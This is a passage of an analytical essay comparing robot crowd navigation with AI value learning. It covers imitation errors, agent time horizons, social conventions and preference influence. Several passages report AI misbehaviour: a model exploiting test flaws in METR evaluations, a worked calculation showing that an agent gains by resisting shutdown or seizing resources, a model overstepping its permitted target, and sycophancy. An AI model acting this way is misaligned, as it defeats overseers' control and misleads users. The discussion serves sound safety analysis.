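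This argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest program, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They propose adding assumptions about which acts count as mistakes, and they call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. People must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody has acted irrationally. Some researchers have built in specific assumptions of this kind, for example by allowing for short-sighted planning and then inferring a person's preferences and biases together.

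Language models offer another source, because human writing is full of remarks such as "she didn't see him" and "he regretted it at once", which distinguish aims from errors. The theorem still holds, because a learner must assume that such remarks are evidence about what people want, but people assume this about one another every day. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is therefore a strong objection to learning values from behavior alone, but a much weaker one to learning them from behavior together with what people say about it.

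### Why a crowd robot seldom needs the motive

A robot in a corridor usually has the same options as the people in the recordings and meets much the same situations. It only needs to get the path right, and all the motives that fit the recordings lead to the same path, so it passes Skalse and colleagues' test. A robot trained by behavior cloning doesn't estimate motives at all. It could safely copy even the porter who secretly wants collisions, as long as it copied what she did and didn't try to fulfil her wishes. Ambitious value learning can't avoid the problem by copying behavior, because it is supposed to avoid repeating people's mistakes.

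The protection is weaker when the surroundings change. The cloned policy lost much of its accuracy in newly staged encounters because they fell outside the range of its recordings, even though it was still only steering a small robot. If a hospital connected its wheelchairs to the doors and the loudspeaker, the wheelchairs could empty the corridor, and the choice of motive would then matter. It would matter less for an AI system that only drafted discharge letters like the ones nurses write. The danger comes from options that the teachers never had, and advanced AI is likely to have many of them.

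### How errors build up

Short encounters also leave little time for mistakes to accumulate. A policy trained by copying a demonstrator learns what to do in the situations the demonstrator got into. If it drifts too close to a wall, where a careful driver seldom went, it has fewer examples to draw on and is more likely to make another mistake.

Let T be the number of decisions and ε the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any one of them, measured in situations the expert visits. A mistake can come at any of the T decisions and, in the worst case, spoil every decision after it, so the expected loss can grow as T²ε. Ross and Bagnell established this bound in 2010. A year later, Ross and colleagues showed that the loss can be closer to Tε if the learner practices and an expert keeps telling it what she would have done in the situations it reaches. *Is Behavior Cloning All You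 Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) sets out both results and explains that the better one requires mistakes to be recoverable, meaning that one wrong choice adds only a little loss if the expert takes over straight afterward.

An ε of 0.001 means one departure in a thousand decisions. The Freiburg wheelchair updates five times a second, so it makes 50 decisions in a ten-second encounter. An AI agent might make 10,000 in a long task.

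| Bound on the loss, in decisions | Encounter (T = 50) | Agent task (T = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected on its own mistakes, Tε | 0.05 | 10 |
| Copied only, T²ε | 2.5 | 100,000 |

For the long task, the bound on pure copying is 100,000 lost decisions, more than the 10,000 the task contains, so it is uninformative. If the first mistake ruined everything after it, the copy would lose an average of 1.3 of 50 decisions in the encounter and about 9,000 of 10,000 in the long task. Its chance of finishing without a mistake would be 95% in the encounter and roughly 1 in 22,000 in the long task.

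Foster and colleagues showed that this analysis is often too pessimistic because it holds ε fixed as tasks get longer, even though longer demonstrations also contain more decisions. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, a candidate policy that would depart from her somewhere in one trip out of ten will almost certainly contradict at least one of a hundred recorded trips, however long the trips are, and the learner can discard it. The policies that remain have only a small chance of departing from her anywhere in a trip. The loss then grows in proportion to T, and it need not grow at all if the total reward at stake stays the same. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make copying less accurate relative to the expert.

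These results assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and that one rule governs every step. For experts who act partly at random, as pedestrians do, the loss can still grow with T². The learner also needs recordings of whole tasks. Recording someone walking down a corridor takes little time, but recording a week-long task takes a week.

A model that copies an expert's writing can match each word exactly because it picks from a fixed list, but a model that steers a wheelchair has to output a speed and an angle, which are nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the errors of a smooth, deterministic copy can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the machine naturally settles down after a disturbance. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot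 distinguish using the recordings. The corrections that keep one on course throw the other off, so a learner cannot copy the expert closely and be sure of staying stable. In a simulation, ordinary behavior cloning ended up further off course than sending no steering commands at all.

Some methods already common in robotics, such as carrying out several planned actions as a block, reduce the problem, and so do demonstrations that show the expert in a wide enough range of positions. The proof also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the machine responds to commands. Engineers do know how a wheelchair responds, but not how the pedestrians around it will. If small disturbances grow by themselves, no method that relies only on observing the expert can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

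Robots make far fewer decisions before an encounter ends than a system does when writing text or code. But errors in steering can build up faster with each decision, so the robot's copying problem is not simply the easier one.

### How long AI agents work

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task the agent is expected to complete half the time, measured in hours of a human expert's time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents often finish several times faster than people. Most of the tasks are in software, and a computer can check whether the agent succeeded.

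Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) gave time horizons of about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks left that could distinguish strong models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

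When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. This cheating made the model's time horizon even harder to interpret. Metavert gives it as about 11 hours if METR counts those runs as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

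Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length, called the time horizon, doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in METR's human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Doublings also vary in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier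 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Horizons are much shorter in messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that their models complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports the results as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Extrapolations from METR's measurements at the same success rate were 33 and 41 times as long.

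An agent that succeeds at a week-long task half the time has not been overwhelmed by compounding errors. If the task took 10,000 decisions and every mistake were fatal, the agent could make only about one mistake per 14,000 decisions to succeed that often. More likely, it makes mistakes and repairs them. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems and the agent can see from a failed test that it needs to try again. Success at such tasks is weaker evidence that an agent would notice it had been inconsiderate, since being inconsiderate doesn't make a test fail.

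### Aims that take time to pay off

Money, computing power, access to other systems and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. AI safety researchers call them instrumental aims when a system pursues them as means to something else. They take time to acquire and bring their benefits later, so a system has reason to pursue them only if it plans far enough ahead.

Suppose an agent does one unit of useful work per decision and can use 100 decisions to acquire computers that double its output. In a task of 10,000 decisions, it would produce 19,800 units with the computers and 10,000 without them. Acquiring them increases total output in any task longer than 200 decisions, but a robot with 50 decisions left couldn't finish acquiring them. Resisting shutdown can also increase output. If an operator is going to switch the agent off halfway through the long task, and the agent can use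 100 decisions to prevent this, it would produce 9,900 units by resisting instead of 5,000. In the ten-second encounter, the robot would lose 25 units if it were switched off halfway through, and it wouldn't have time to prevent the shutdown.

The calculation doesn't depend on the kind of work. Over a month, control of the hospital's doors would help the porter who dislikes closeness keep people away, the considerate one prevent hold-ups, and the one who fears blame avoid collisions. So a robot that passes people politely for ten seconds gives no information about whether a system with the same reward would try to take over the doors. Its recordings also don't show how strongly people would object, because nobody in them tried to take over the doors.

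An agent with an incentive to gain unauthorized access won't necessarily act on it. The agent has to give weight to distant results, and completing a week's work doesn't prove that it plans a week ahead. Its reward may also penalize unauthorized access. Most people who pursue long projects don't take other people's keys, so a system that learns from long stretches of human life has examples of restraint to draw on.

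Training can evidently make a large difference. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test covers overreach in pursuit of a task, not resistance to being switched off. The Freiburg wheelchair could not fail either kind of test because it can only move across the floor.

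## When people react to the machine that is learning from them

People in the corridor respond to the robot. If a robotic wheelchair drifts left, an oncoming nurse drifts right, and the wheelchair has partly caused her new path. AI assistants affect their users too, who reword a request after a bad answer and may leave the conversation believing something new. The comparison looks strong here, because roboticists learned early that a robot that ignores people's reactions does badly in a crowd even if it predicts everything else correctly.

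### Why a careful robot freezes

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem in 2010. A robot predicts where each person will go, treats those places as occupied and looks for a path through the remaining space. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains that this fails because the robot can only estimate people's speed and direction, so its predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks. Suppose a nurse is walking down the middle of a corridor 3 meters wide, and the robot can estimate her sideways speed only to within 0.3 meters per second. After one second, she could be anywhere in a strip 0.6 meters wide. After five seconds, that strip fills the corridor. Every path then looks unsafe, so the robot stops or swerves wildly, although people are getting through the same space without trouble.

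Several groups tried to solve this with better prediction. They built more accurate models of individual walkers or simply capped the uncertainty. This helps in sparse crowds, but Trautman argues that uncertainty is not the root of the problem. Suppose the robot knows exactly where three colleagues walking side by side will go if nothing gets in their way. The gaps between them are too narrow for a wheelchair, so the robot still finds no path. In reality, the colleagues would close up or fall in behind one another when they saw the robot coming, but its forecast leaves out their reaction to it.

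The remedy is to predict everyone's paths together, including the robot's own. Trautman and Krause's model starts from separate predictions and multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor, ψ:

p(all paths) ∝ ψ × p(robot's path) × p(first person's path) × p(second person's path) × …

The factor ψ is close to 1 if everyone stays well apart and much smaller if any two come too close. Suppose a nurse and a wheelchair are heading straight for each other. Each, considered alone, has an 80% chance of going straight and a 20% chance of moving aside. Let ψ be 0.01 if both go straight and 1 otherwise.

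| Wheelchair | Nurse | Predicted separately | Predicted jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | Straight on | 64% | 1.7% |
| Straight on | Aside | 16% | 43.7% |
| Aside | Straight on | 16% | 43.7% |
| Aside | Aside | 4% | 10.9% |

The nurse's chance of moving aside rises from 20% to about 55% only because the model assumes that people avoid collisions. With continuous curves, the most probable combination is often for both to move over a little. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, watches what people do, and recalculates. The Freiburg wheelchair scores joint paths for the same reason, and Trautman describes its features as an extension of this model.

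### Three months in a cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A robot had to cross 6 meters of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain while 5 to 30 people got their food. Customers hardly noticed the first version, so the researchers gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. They completed 488 runs with five navigation methods, including a human driving the robot by remote control.

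An operator stopped the robot if it came within a meter of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding the other, and the researchers counted those runs as unsafe. The planner that predicted each person separately was unsafe in 63% of runs, compared with 28% for the basic joint model and 19% for a version that also allowed for several places each person might be going.

These totals exaggerate the difference, because the separate planner happened to face denser crowds. The paper gives counts for each level of density, which makes it possible to estimate how the joint models would have done with the separate planner's mix of crowds:

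| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe in equally dense crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint, one destination each | 89 | 28% | about 42% |
| Joint, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% | about 32% |

The adjusted figures suggest that the full joint model halved the rate of unsafe runs, rather than cutting it to less than a third, but they rest on few runs in the densest crowds. The basic joint model also beat the separate planner despite having a cruder model of where individuals were going, which supports Trautman's diagnosis. The separate planner often directed the robot to creep along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid a collision. Customers knew from signs that a robot was present, and the operator always stood within a few meters. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that this probably influenced the crowd.

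A simpler planner drove straight toward its goal and slowed or stopped for anyone in the way. It was always safe, but it made no progress in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square meter.

### Learning how people adjust to one another

Trautman and Krause wrote the avoidance factor by hand, but inverse reinforcement learning can estimate it from recordings. Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, assumed that everyone in a crowd jointly minimizes a shared cost made up of effort, departures from each person's preferred velocity, closeness and expected collisions. They learned the weights from 22 short scenes in a shopping mall and then reconstructed 99 scenes from a university campus. If everyone had kept a constant velocity, there would have been 38 collisions. The real recordings contained 2 by the same measure, and the two versions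 of the learned model produced 4 and 0. Gonon and Billard also used the learned costs to plan a robotic wheelchair's movements, which often fitted in well with those of the people around it, although they judged this only qualitatively.

A model that gives everyone in a crowd the same preference weights cannot represent both a hurried walker and a cautious one. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates separate weights for each person and uses game theory to predict how they would respond to one another. At a busy campus intersection, its average error in predicted position was 0.26 meters, compared with 0.40 for a method with one set of weights. That is a reduction of about a third, although the abstract describes it as more than a twofold improvement.

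The data are also a weak test of reactions. Chandra and colleagues built their 500 three-person scenes by combining 20 individual tracks, so many scenes probably contain people who never met. No robot took part. *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (2025) reports that with a game model added to ordinary imitation, 50 demonstrations were enough to come close to the policy the learner was trying to reproduce. Such methods can make good use of small datasets, but they can only learn the reactions the data contain.

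### What recordings of people leave out

Training a robot on how people walk among other people assumes that they will respond to the robot as they would to a person. Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016), in *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, tested this in a gymnasium. Seven people walked through a gate while a robot crossed their path in a straight line at a steady 1.4 meters per second. When two people cross, whoever is ahead at the start normally passes first, because swapping the order takes extra effort. With the robot, walkers started ahead in 174 of the 243 trials but gave way in 70 of those (40%), and walkers who started behind never went first.

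The group then programmed the same model of robot to avoid people the way people avoid one another. *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot* (Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues, 2018) reports that walkers who were ahead gave way in only 22 of 166 trials, or 13%. The two experiments are not perfectly comparable, because the second used ten different walkers, who knew that the robot might adapt to them. Still, the drop suggests that people in the first experiment were reacting less to the robot being a machine than to the fact that it would not change course.

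This creates a trap for a learner. A robot trained on the 2016 trials would conclude that people tend to let robots go first. If it acted on that, people would keep giving way and new recordings would confirm the conclusion. A robot trained on the 2018 trials would learn that people usually keep their place. Both would be right about their data, because people's reactions depend on how the robot behaves. Engineers who change the behavior therefore need to collect the reactions again. (A capable planner might also exploit people's readiness to give way, which is a problem of optimization.)

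People's reactions to robots and to other people may differ less in head-on encounters. Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a socially acceptable collision avoidance for a mobile robot*, had 14 people each walk toward a robot nine times, after telling them it would not turn aside. The participants avoided the robot much as people avoid one another.

### Should a robot have human manners?

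Shiomi and colleagues argue that a robot should avoid people the way people avoid each other. They had seen a pedestrian notice their robot late and jump aside, although it was already on a path that would have missed him. A path can be free of collisions and still cause a dangerous reaction if people don't expect it. The group therefore gave a robot a model of human avoidance, and in two-hour field trials in a real pedestrian area, it was safer than a conventional planner and comfortable for the people around it. Copying the numbers from human movement was not enough, however, because the robot accelerated slowly and could not step sideways. The researchers had to make its avoidance response 1.5 times as strong to get a path similar to a person's.

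In *Be a Robot! Robot Navigation Patterns in a Path Crossing Scenario*, participants steered a robot while someone crossed its path. They favored driving straight toward the goal and stopping if a collision seemed possible. Gallo, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues (2022) proposed such recognizably machine-like behavior as a design principle in *Exploring Machine-like Behaviors for Socially Acceptable Robot Navigation in Elevators*. It is easier to predict, and it doesn't suggest that the robot has social skills it lacks.

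NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation* describes follow-up research on delivery robots that share elevators with office workers. Survey respondents did not always expect robots to follow human conventions, particularly about who goes first. In a further study, participants waited for an elevator with a robot that a researcher secretly controlled. They liked the robot to have a fixed waiting place because they could see it and rely on it, but they also wanted the robot to adapt when the situation changed. When a robot edged forward to claim priority, most people understood, but they found it aggressive and thought only an urgent errand could justify it.

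Both camps want people to know what the robot will do next. Human-like motion relies on expectations people already have, while machine-like motion requires them to learn a few simple new ones. Crowding matters a great deal. The simple cafeteria planner's policy of driving straight and stopping could not get it through a dense crowd, but that policy may be enough for a linen robot in a quiet corridor.

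The elevator studies also suggest that people hold robots to different norms than people. A person may step forward first because she is in a hurry, but a robot carrying linen doesn't have that reason. Engineers can't learn how much a robot should defer to people by recording more people at elevators. The Freiburg group's method can also learn from a person who drives the robot by remote control, which offers a way around this problem. The driver shows what she thinks a robot should do, and the people nearby react to a real robot. But she also brings her own habits, and she understands the scene better than the robot will. In *Robots Waiting for the Elevator*, Racca, Willamowski and colleagues (2025) instead trained a robot on experts' judgments of where it should wait. This is slow and expensive, because the experts have to know the local norms, the robot and its job.

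### Keeping right or showing which way

A September 2026 study separates keeping to the customary side of a corridor from making it clear early which side one will take, two things that usually go together. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people, mostly students in their early twenties, walk up and down a laboratory hallway 2 meters wide and 5.8 meters long. The participants played factory inspectors who had to put stickers on a board at each end, and a slow robot came toward them on every trip. Each person met five versions of the robot, in varying order.

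Three of the versions signaled a side by steering toward it early. One of these picked its side at random and stuck to it, one chose the side the person seemed less likely to take, and one, called Social Momentum, exaggerated whichever way the robot and the person were already beginning to pass. Another version signaled only which end of the hallway it was heading for, and the last did not signal.

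To choose a signal, the robot estimates what an observer would infer from its movement. In this estimate, the observer gives each possible intention a probability proportional to exp(−C/λ), where C is how badly the movement fits that intention and λ is the observer's inattention. If C is one unit lower for passing on the right than for passing on the left, an attentive observer with λ = 0.5 is 88% sure the robot will pass on the right, but a distracted one with λ = 5 is only 55% sure. The robot therefore has reason to make its movements more obvious than efficiency requires.

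The researchers measured how long before the closest approach the pair had settled on a comfortable clearance:

| Robot's behavior | Settled in advance by | Competence rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 5.75 |
| Random side | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| Side chosen to suit the person | 1.16 s | 5.66 |
| No signal | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| Signals its destination | 0.08 s | 4.62 |

A convention clearly influenced the encounters, since 69% of them ended with the pair passing on the same side (the customary side differs between countries). But following the convention was not associated with better performance. With the robots that signaled no side, the person made the choice, so the pairs passed on the customary side most often, in 76% and 81% of encounters, but they also settled on a side latest. The random robot followed the convention only about half the time, yet people settled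 on a side about a second earlier with it than with the robot that gave no signal.

A learner that looked for norms in recordings of this hallway would find the 69% and could easily miss the signaling. A convention helps because both parties know what to expect, and a clear early movement can have the same effect. Conventions may still be useful, since the experiment did not test a robot that both signaled and always kept to the customary side. People rated the random robot no more competent than the silent one, and some complained that it did not adapt to them. Goyal and colleagues added the timing measure after the experiment, as an exploratory analysis. When people were asked directly whether they could quickly tell where the robot was trying to go, their answers did not differ significantly between versions.

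A second group of 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They too settled earlier with the signaling robots, with a lead time of 2.35 seconds for Social Momentum compared with 0.81 for the silent robot. Their ratings showed no clear preference, so the signaling apparently affected how they walked but not what they thought of the robots.

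All five versions predicted that the person would keep walking at the same velocity. With one person in a hallway, a robot that signals clearly and updates its plan 20 times a second can evidently manage without the joint predictions needed in a packed cafeteria.

### When the reaction changes what people want

When a company trains an AI assistant on old conversations, the assistant learns from users who were responding to other people or to an earlier model. Users will respond differently to the new one. If its answers are more reliable, for example, users may stop checking them. The lesson from robotics applies well here. A prediction of what people will do has to account for the system's own behavior, and the data go out of date when that behavior changes.

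In the corridor, however, the reaction leaves the standard of success alone. A nurse who steps aside for a wheelchair still wants to reach her ward and still likes as much room as before, so engineers can ask her afterward whether it passed well. An assistant can change how its user would answer such a question. Suppose a patient regularly talks to one about quarrels with her daughter. At first she values candor, but months of flattery could teach her to prefer flattery. She might score the two kinds of assistant out of 10 like this:

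| Assistant | By her original preferences | By her preferences after months of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 7 | 5 |
| Flattering | 4 | 9 |

A candid assistant leaves the patient's preferences unchanged and earns a rating of 7, while a flattering one eventually earns a 9. A developer who compares the final ratings will choose flattery, even though the patient would have rejected it at the start. Always using her original preferences doesn't solve the problem, because she might change her mind for good reasons, such as learning something new about her daughter.

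*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll, Foote, Dragan and colleagues, puts this problem into mathematical form. It shows that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways those people would not want. It then compares eight ways of defining the right objective when preferences change. Each one either permits some undesirable influence or is so cautious that it rules out useful help. Changing someone's tastes usually takes time to benefit the system, so the crowd robot's short planning horizon also protects against this problem.

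It protects assistants less well, because developers also select between models using people's ratings, which can favor flattery without any model planning months ahead. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become excessively agreeable. OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check.

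*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how flattering answers affect users. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, which shows why a user's approval is a poor check on this kind of influence. The experiments measured changes in judgment and intention after brief contact, so they do not establish that anyone's deeper values changed.

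Evidence from ordinary use suggests the same. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs or value judgments, or leading users to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm. The study measured the potential for harm in the text and could not follow what happened to users afterward.

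This problem may also arise to some extent in corridors. If every robot in a hospital drove like the one in the 2016 gymnasium trials, the staff might come to accept that people make way for machines, and a later survey would record their approval. The walkers in those trials each met the robot only a few dozen times, which is too few to reveal such a change.

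## Whose norms the machine learns

So far, everyone in the corridor has wanted much the same thing, to get past the others without fuss, so a robot could treat the whole crowd as a single teacher. When people want different things, it matters whose behavior the robot copies, and whether it should copy behavior at all.

### Two games for two walkers

Suppose a porter and a nurse are walking toward each other and each must choose a side. If both keep to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass easily and each gains 1. If they choose differently, they end up face to face and gain nothing. The porter's gain comes first in each cell:

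| | Nurse keeps right | Nurse keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| Porter keeps right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Porter keeps left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the share of people in the building who keep right. Someone who keeps right can expect to gain *p* from the next encounter, and someone who keeps left 1 − *p*, so keeping right is better whenever *p* is more than half. If 80% of people keep right, the other 20% have a reason to switch and the majority has none, so people will follow the convention without signs or fines. The philosopher David Lewis analyzed conventions in roughly this way in 1969.

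A rule about which side to walk on is unusually easy for a robot to learn. Almost everyone follows it in plain view, and the reason to follow it is that most people do. Counting how many people walk on each side therefore tells the robot all it needs to know about which side to take. Even a rough count is enough if it identifies the majority correctly.

Now suppose a surgeon and a cleaner reach a narrow doorway together. Whoever goes first saves five seconds and the other loses five. Each can insist or hold back, and if both do the same, chance decides, so on average neither gains. The surgeon's gain comes first:

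| | Cleaner insists | Cleaner holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon insists | 0, 0 | 5, −5 |
| Surgeon holds back | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |

If only the seconds counted, both would always insist, because insisting saves time whatever the other person does. But suppose recordings show the cleaner holding back nine times out of ten. Something outside the table must explain this. Surgeons may often be on their way to an emergency, or the cleaner may be afraid that the surgeon will complain to her supervisor. The hospital would probably want a robot to respect the first reason and ignore the second, but the recordings could be identical in both cases, so they can't establish who ought to yield. Even if a learner correctly identified the motive as fear, somebody would still have to judge that fear is a bad basis for the rule.

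Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021), in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, asked 116 people in the United States and Canada about a conflict of this kind. They looked at sketches of a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or airport and imagined themselves as pedestrians or passengers. In one sketch, the cart was stuck behind a walker who had other people on one side and traffic pylons on the other. Most of the "pedestrians" said they would clear the way. Many explained that they would feel anxious with the cart behind them or might get hit, and only two said the cart had the right of way. The "passengers" mostly wanted the cart to stay behind the walker, and in 11 comments they said it shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way.

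The two groups answered slightly different questions about an imaginary cart, so the gap between their answers does not precisely measure how much they disagree, but the pedestrians' reasons are still informative. A robot that watched them clear the way would learn that people let carts through, but not that many did so because the cart worried them. For the same reason, the gymnasium trials in which walkers gave way to a robot that did not yield are limited evidence about who should go first.

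### A wheelchair that learned to keep right

Johnson and Kuipers place all social norms on one spectrum, from principles about lying and stealing to conventions such as driving on the right. In their view, norms across the whole spectrum steer people away from selfish choices and toward what benefits society. They illustrate this conflict between self-interest and social benefit with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by breaking the rule, whatever the other does. But the norm their robot learned fits the porter and the nurse's game, where nobody gains by breaking it. Learning that norm is therefore a poor test of whether a machine can learn the norms that restrain selfishness.

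The experiment worked well as a test of learning a convention. The robot, a wheelchair called Vulcan, drove around campus buildings at the University of Michigan and recorded where people walked in each corridor, on a scale from 0 at the left wall to 1 at the right wall. The software divided this scale into bins and counted how often people were in each one, given which parts of the corridor other people occupied and which way they were heading. It then penalized positions where people seldom walked when choosing the wheelchair's path. Because the scale was relative to the walls, the counts also applied to corridors that Vulcan had never visited.

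Johnson and Kuipers ran the wheelchair for about 90 minutes with its old planner and another 90 with the new one, among people who didn't know about the experiment. Its average position in the corridor moved from 0.48 to 0.66. It passed oncoming people on the customary side in 59.5% of 42 encounters with the old planner and 88.5% of 61 with the new one. The average passing distance was about half a meter with both planners, because the wheelchair had learned which side to pass on but not how much room to leave.

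The method treats any bias in where people walk as a norm the robot should follow. This is safe when the bias reflects a convention. But if cleaners kept close to the wall because doctors had snapped at them for being in the way, the wheelchair would treat that bias as a norm too.

When the wheelchair kept right, pedestrians also moved further right, by 15 to 20 centimeters in the corridors. Johnson and Kuipers take this as a sign that following a norm encourages others to follow it, as the first game predicts. But part of the shift may be people leaving space for a wheelchair on the other side.

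### How far walkers share their norms

Walkers within one building share roughly the same norms, but walkers in different countries share them less. The usual argument against the comparison is therefore weaker between countries, because it depends on walkers sharing their norms while people disagree about values.

Xiao, Mead and Mirsky (2023), in *Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation*, compared 145 staged encounters in the United States with 100 in Israel. In each one, a member of the research team walked straight toward a stranger in a busy place and stepped to the left or right when they were about a meter apart. Sometimes the team member looked in the direction of the step and sometimes in the opposite direction. All of them were local to the country where they walked. The figures show how often the two people gently bumped into each other:

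| What the team member did | United States | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped left | 1% | 35% |
| Stepped right | 3% | 40% |
| Looked where they were going | 0% | 23% |
| Looked the other way | 3% | 54% |

In the American encounters, there was a bump, a brush or a sudden swerve 46% of the time when the team member stepped left and 31% of the time when they stepped right. This suggests that people there expected a step to the right. In Israel, the side made no significant difference. Xiao and colleagues conclude that keeping right is a default in the United States but not in Israel, and that Israelis are less averse to contact with strangers.

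The American encounters were in a campus hallway and the Israeli ones on a campus sidewalk, so some of the large gap in bumps could come from the width of the path or the density of the crowd. One campus is also a small sample of a country. The gaze result is more reliable because it compares encounters at the same site. Looking the wrong way more than doubled the rate of bumps in Israel and raised the share of encounters that went wrong in the United States from 25% to 48%. People at both sites apparently used the other person's gaze to decide which way to go, even though only the Americans had a preferred side. As in the hallway experiments of Goyal and colleagues, a clear signal could partly replace a convention.

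A much larger collection has since become available. *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings made with seven robot platforms at eight sites in Germany, Japan, Singapore, Spain and the United States. Seven sites are university campuses and one is a science museum. Overhead cameras at seven of the eight sites captured about 72,000 pedestrian paths. When two people came within four meters of each other, the researchers noted where each person was when they were closest.

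People tended to pass on the side their country drives on. The tendency was strong in Germany and the United States. In Japan and Singapore, where people drive on the left, it was weaker, particularly in narrow corridors. Those sites were also more crowded, and people there often followed one another in lines, so many of the closest approaches were in front or behind. In open areas, people everywhere kept a similar distance in front of them. They accepted less room at their sides in corridors, but Marpally and colleagues caution against attributing differences in side clearance to culture, because the corridors varied in width.

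Operators' manners also depended on the robot. Some operators could make their robots say "Excuse me" or "Attention, robot here". Remote operators in Singapore and Spain used such phrases far more than people in Japan who walked holding a suitcase-shaped robot, since passersby there responded mainly to the person. Operators in Singapore, whose four-legged robot was at most 40 centimeters tall, used the phrases in a wider range of crowds than operators of the 1.33-meter robot in Spain, probably because people could easily overlook the smaller robot.

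Marpally and colleagues also tested whether existing models work on the new recordings. They trained five models on two older collections, which are small and mostly outdoor, to predict the next 4.8 seconds of a person's path from the previous 3.2. Each model made 20 predictions, and only the best one was scored. The average error across the five models was 0.24 meters on the older collections and 0.34 on the new one, or 0.62 on the new one when only moving people were included.

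The models evidently did worse in unfamiliar places, but unfamiliar norms may not be the reason. The new recordings, from five countries, also contain different crowds, layouts and activities, such as museum visitors who stop to look at exhibits. The results for two models that steer robots by camera are ambiguous in the same way. The better one ended 0.85 meters from the human driver's position on the new recordings and 0.46 meters on the Austin campus recordings, but it had trained on the Austin data. On another recent dataset, its error was 0.83 meters, almost the same as on the new recordings. These recordings now make it possible to test the effect of norms more directly, by training a model on some countries and trying it in another.

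Conventions that vary by place are still easy to learn if the robot has its location. A few minutes of observation would be enough to learn which side people prefer. Pooling data from different places is riskier. If half the walkers in the training data are German and keep right, and half are Japanese and keep left, the robot could end up treating the middle of the corridor as no worse than either side. Tolerance for contact is harder to adjust for because it varies within a crowd, so no single clearance will suit everyone.

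### Learning people's prejudices

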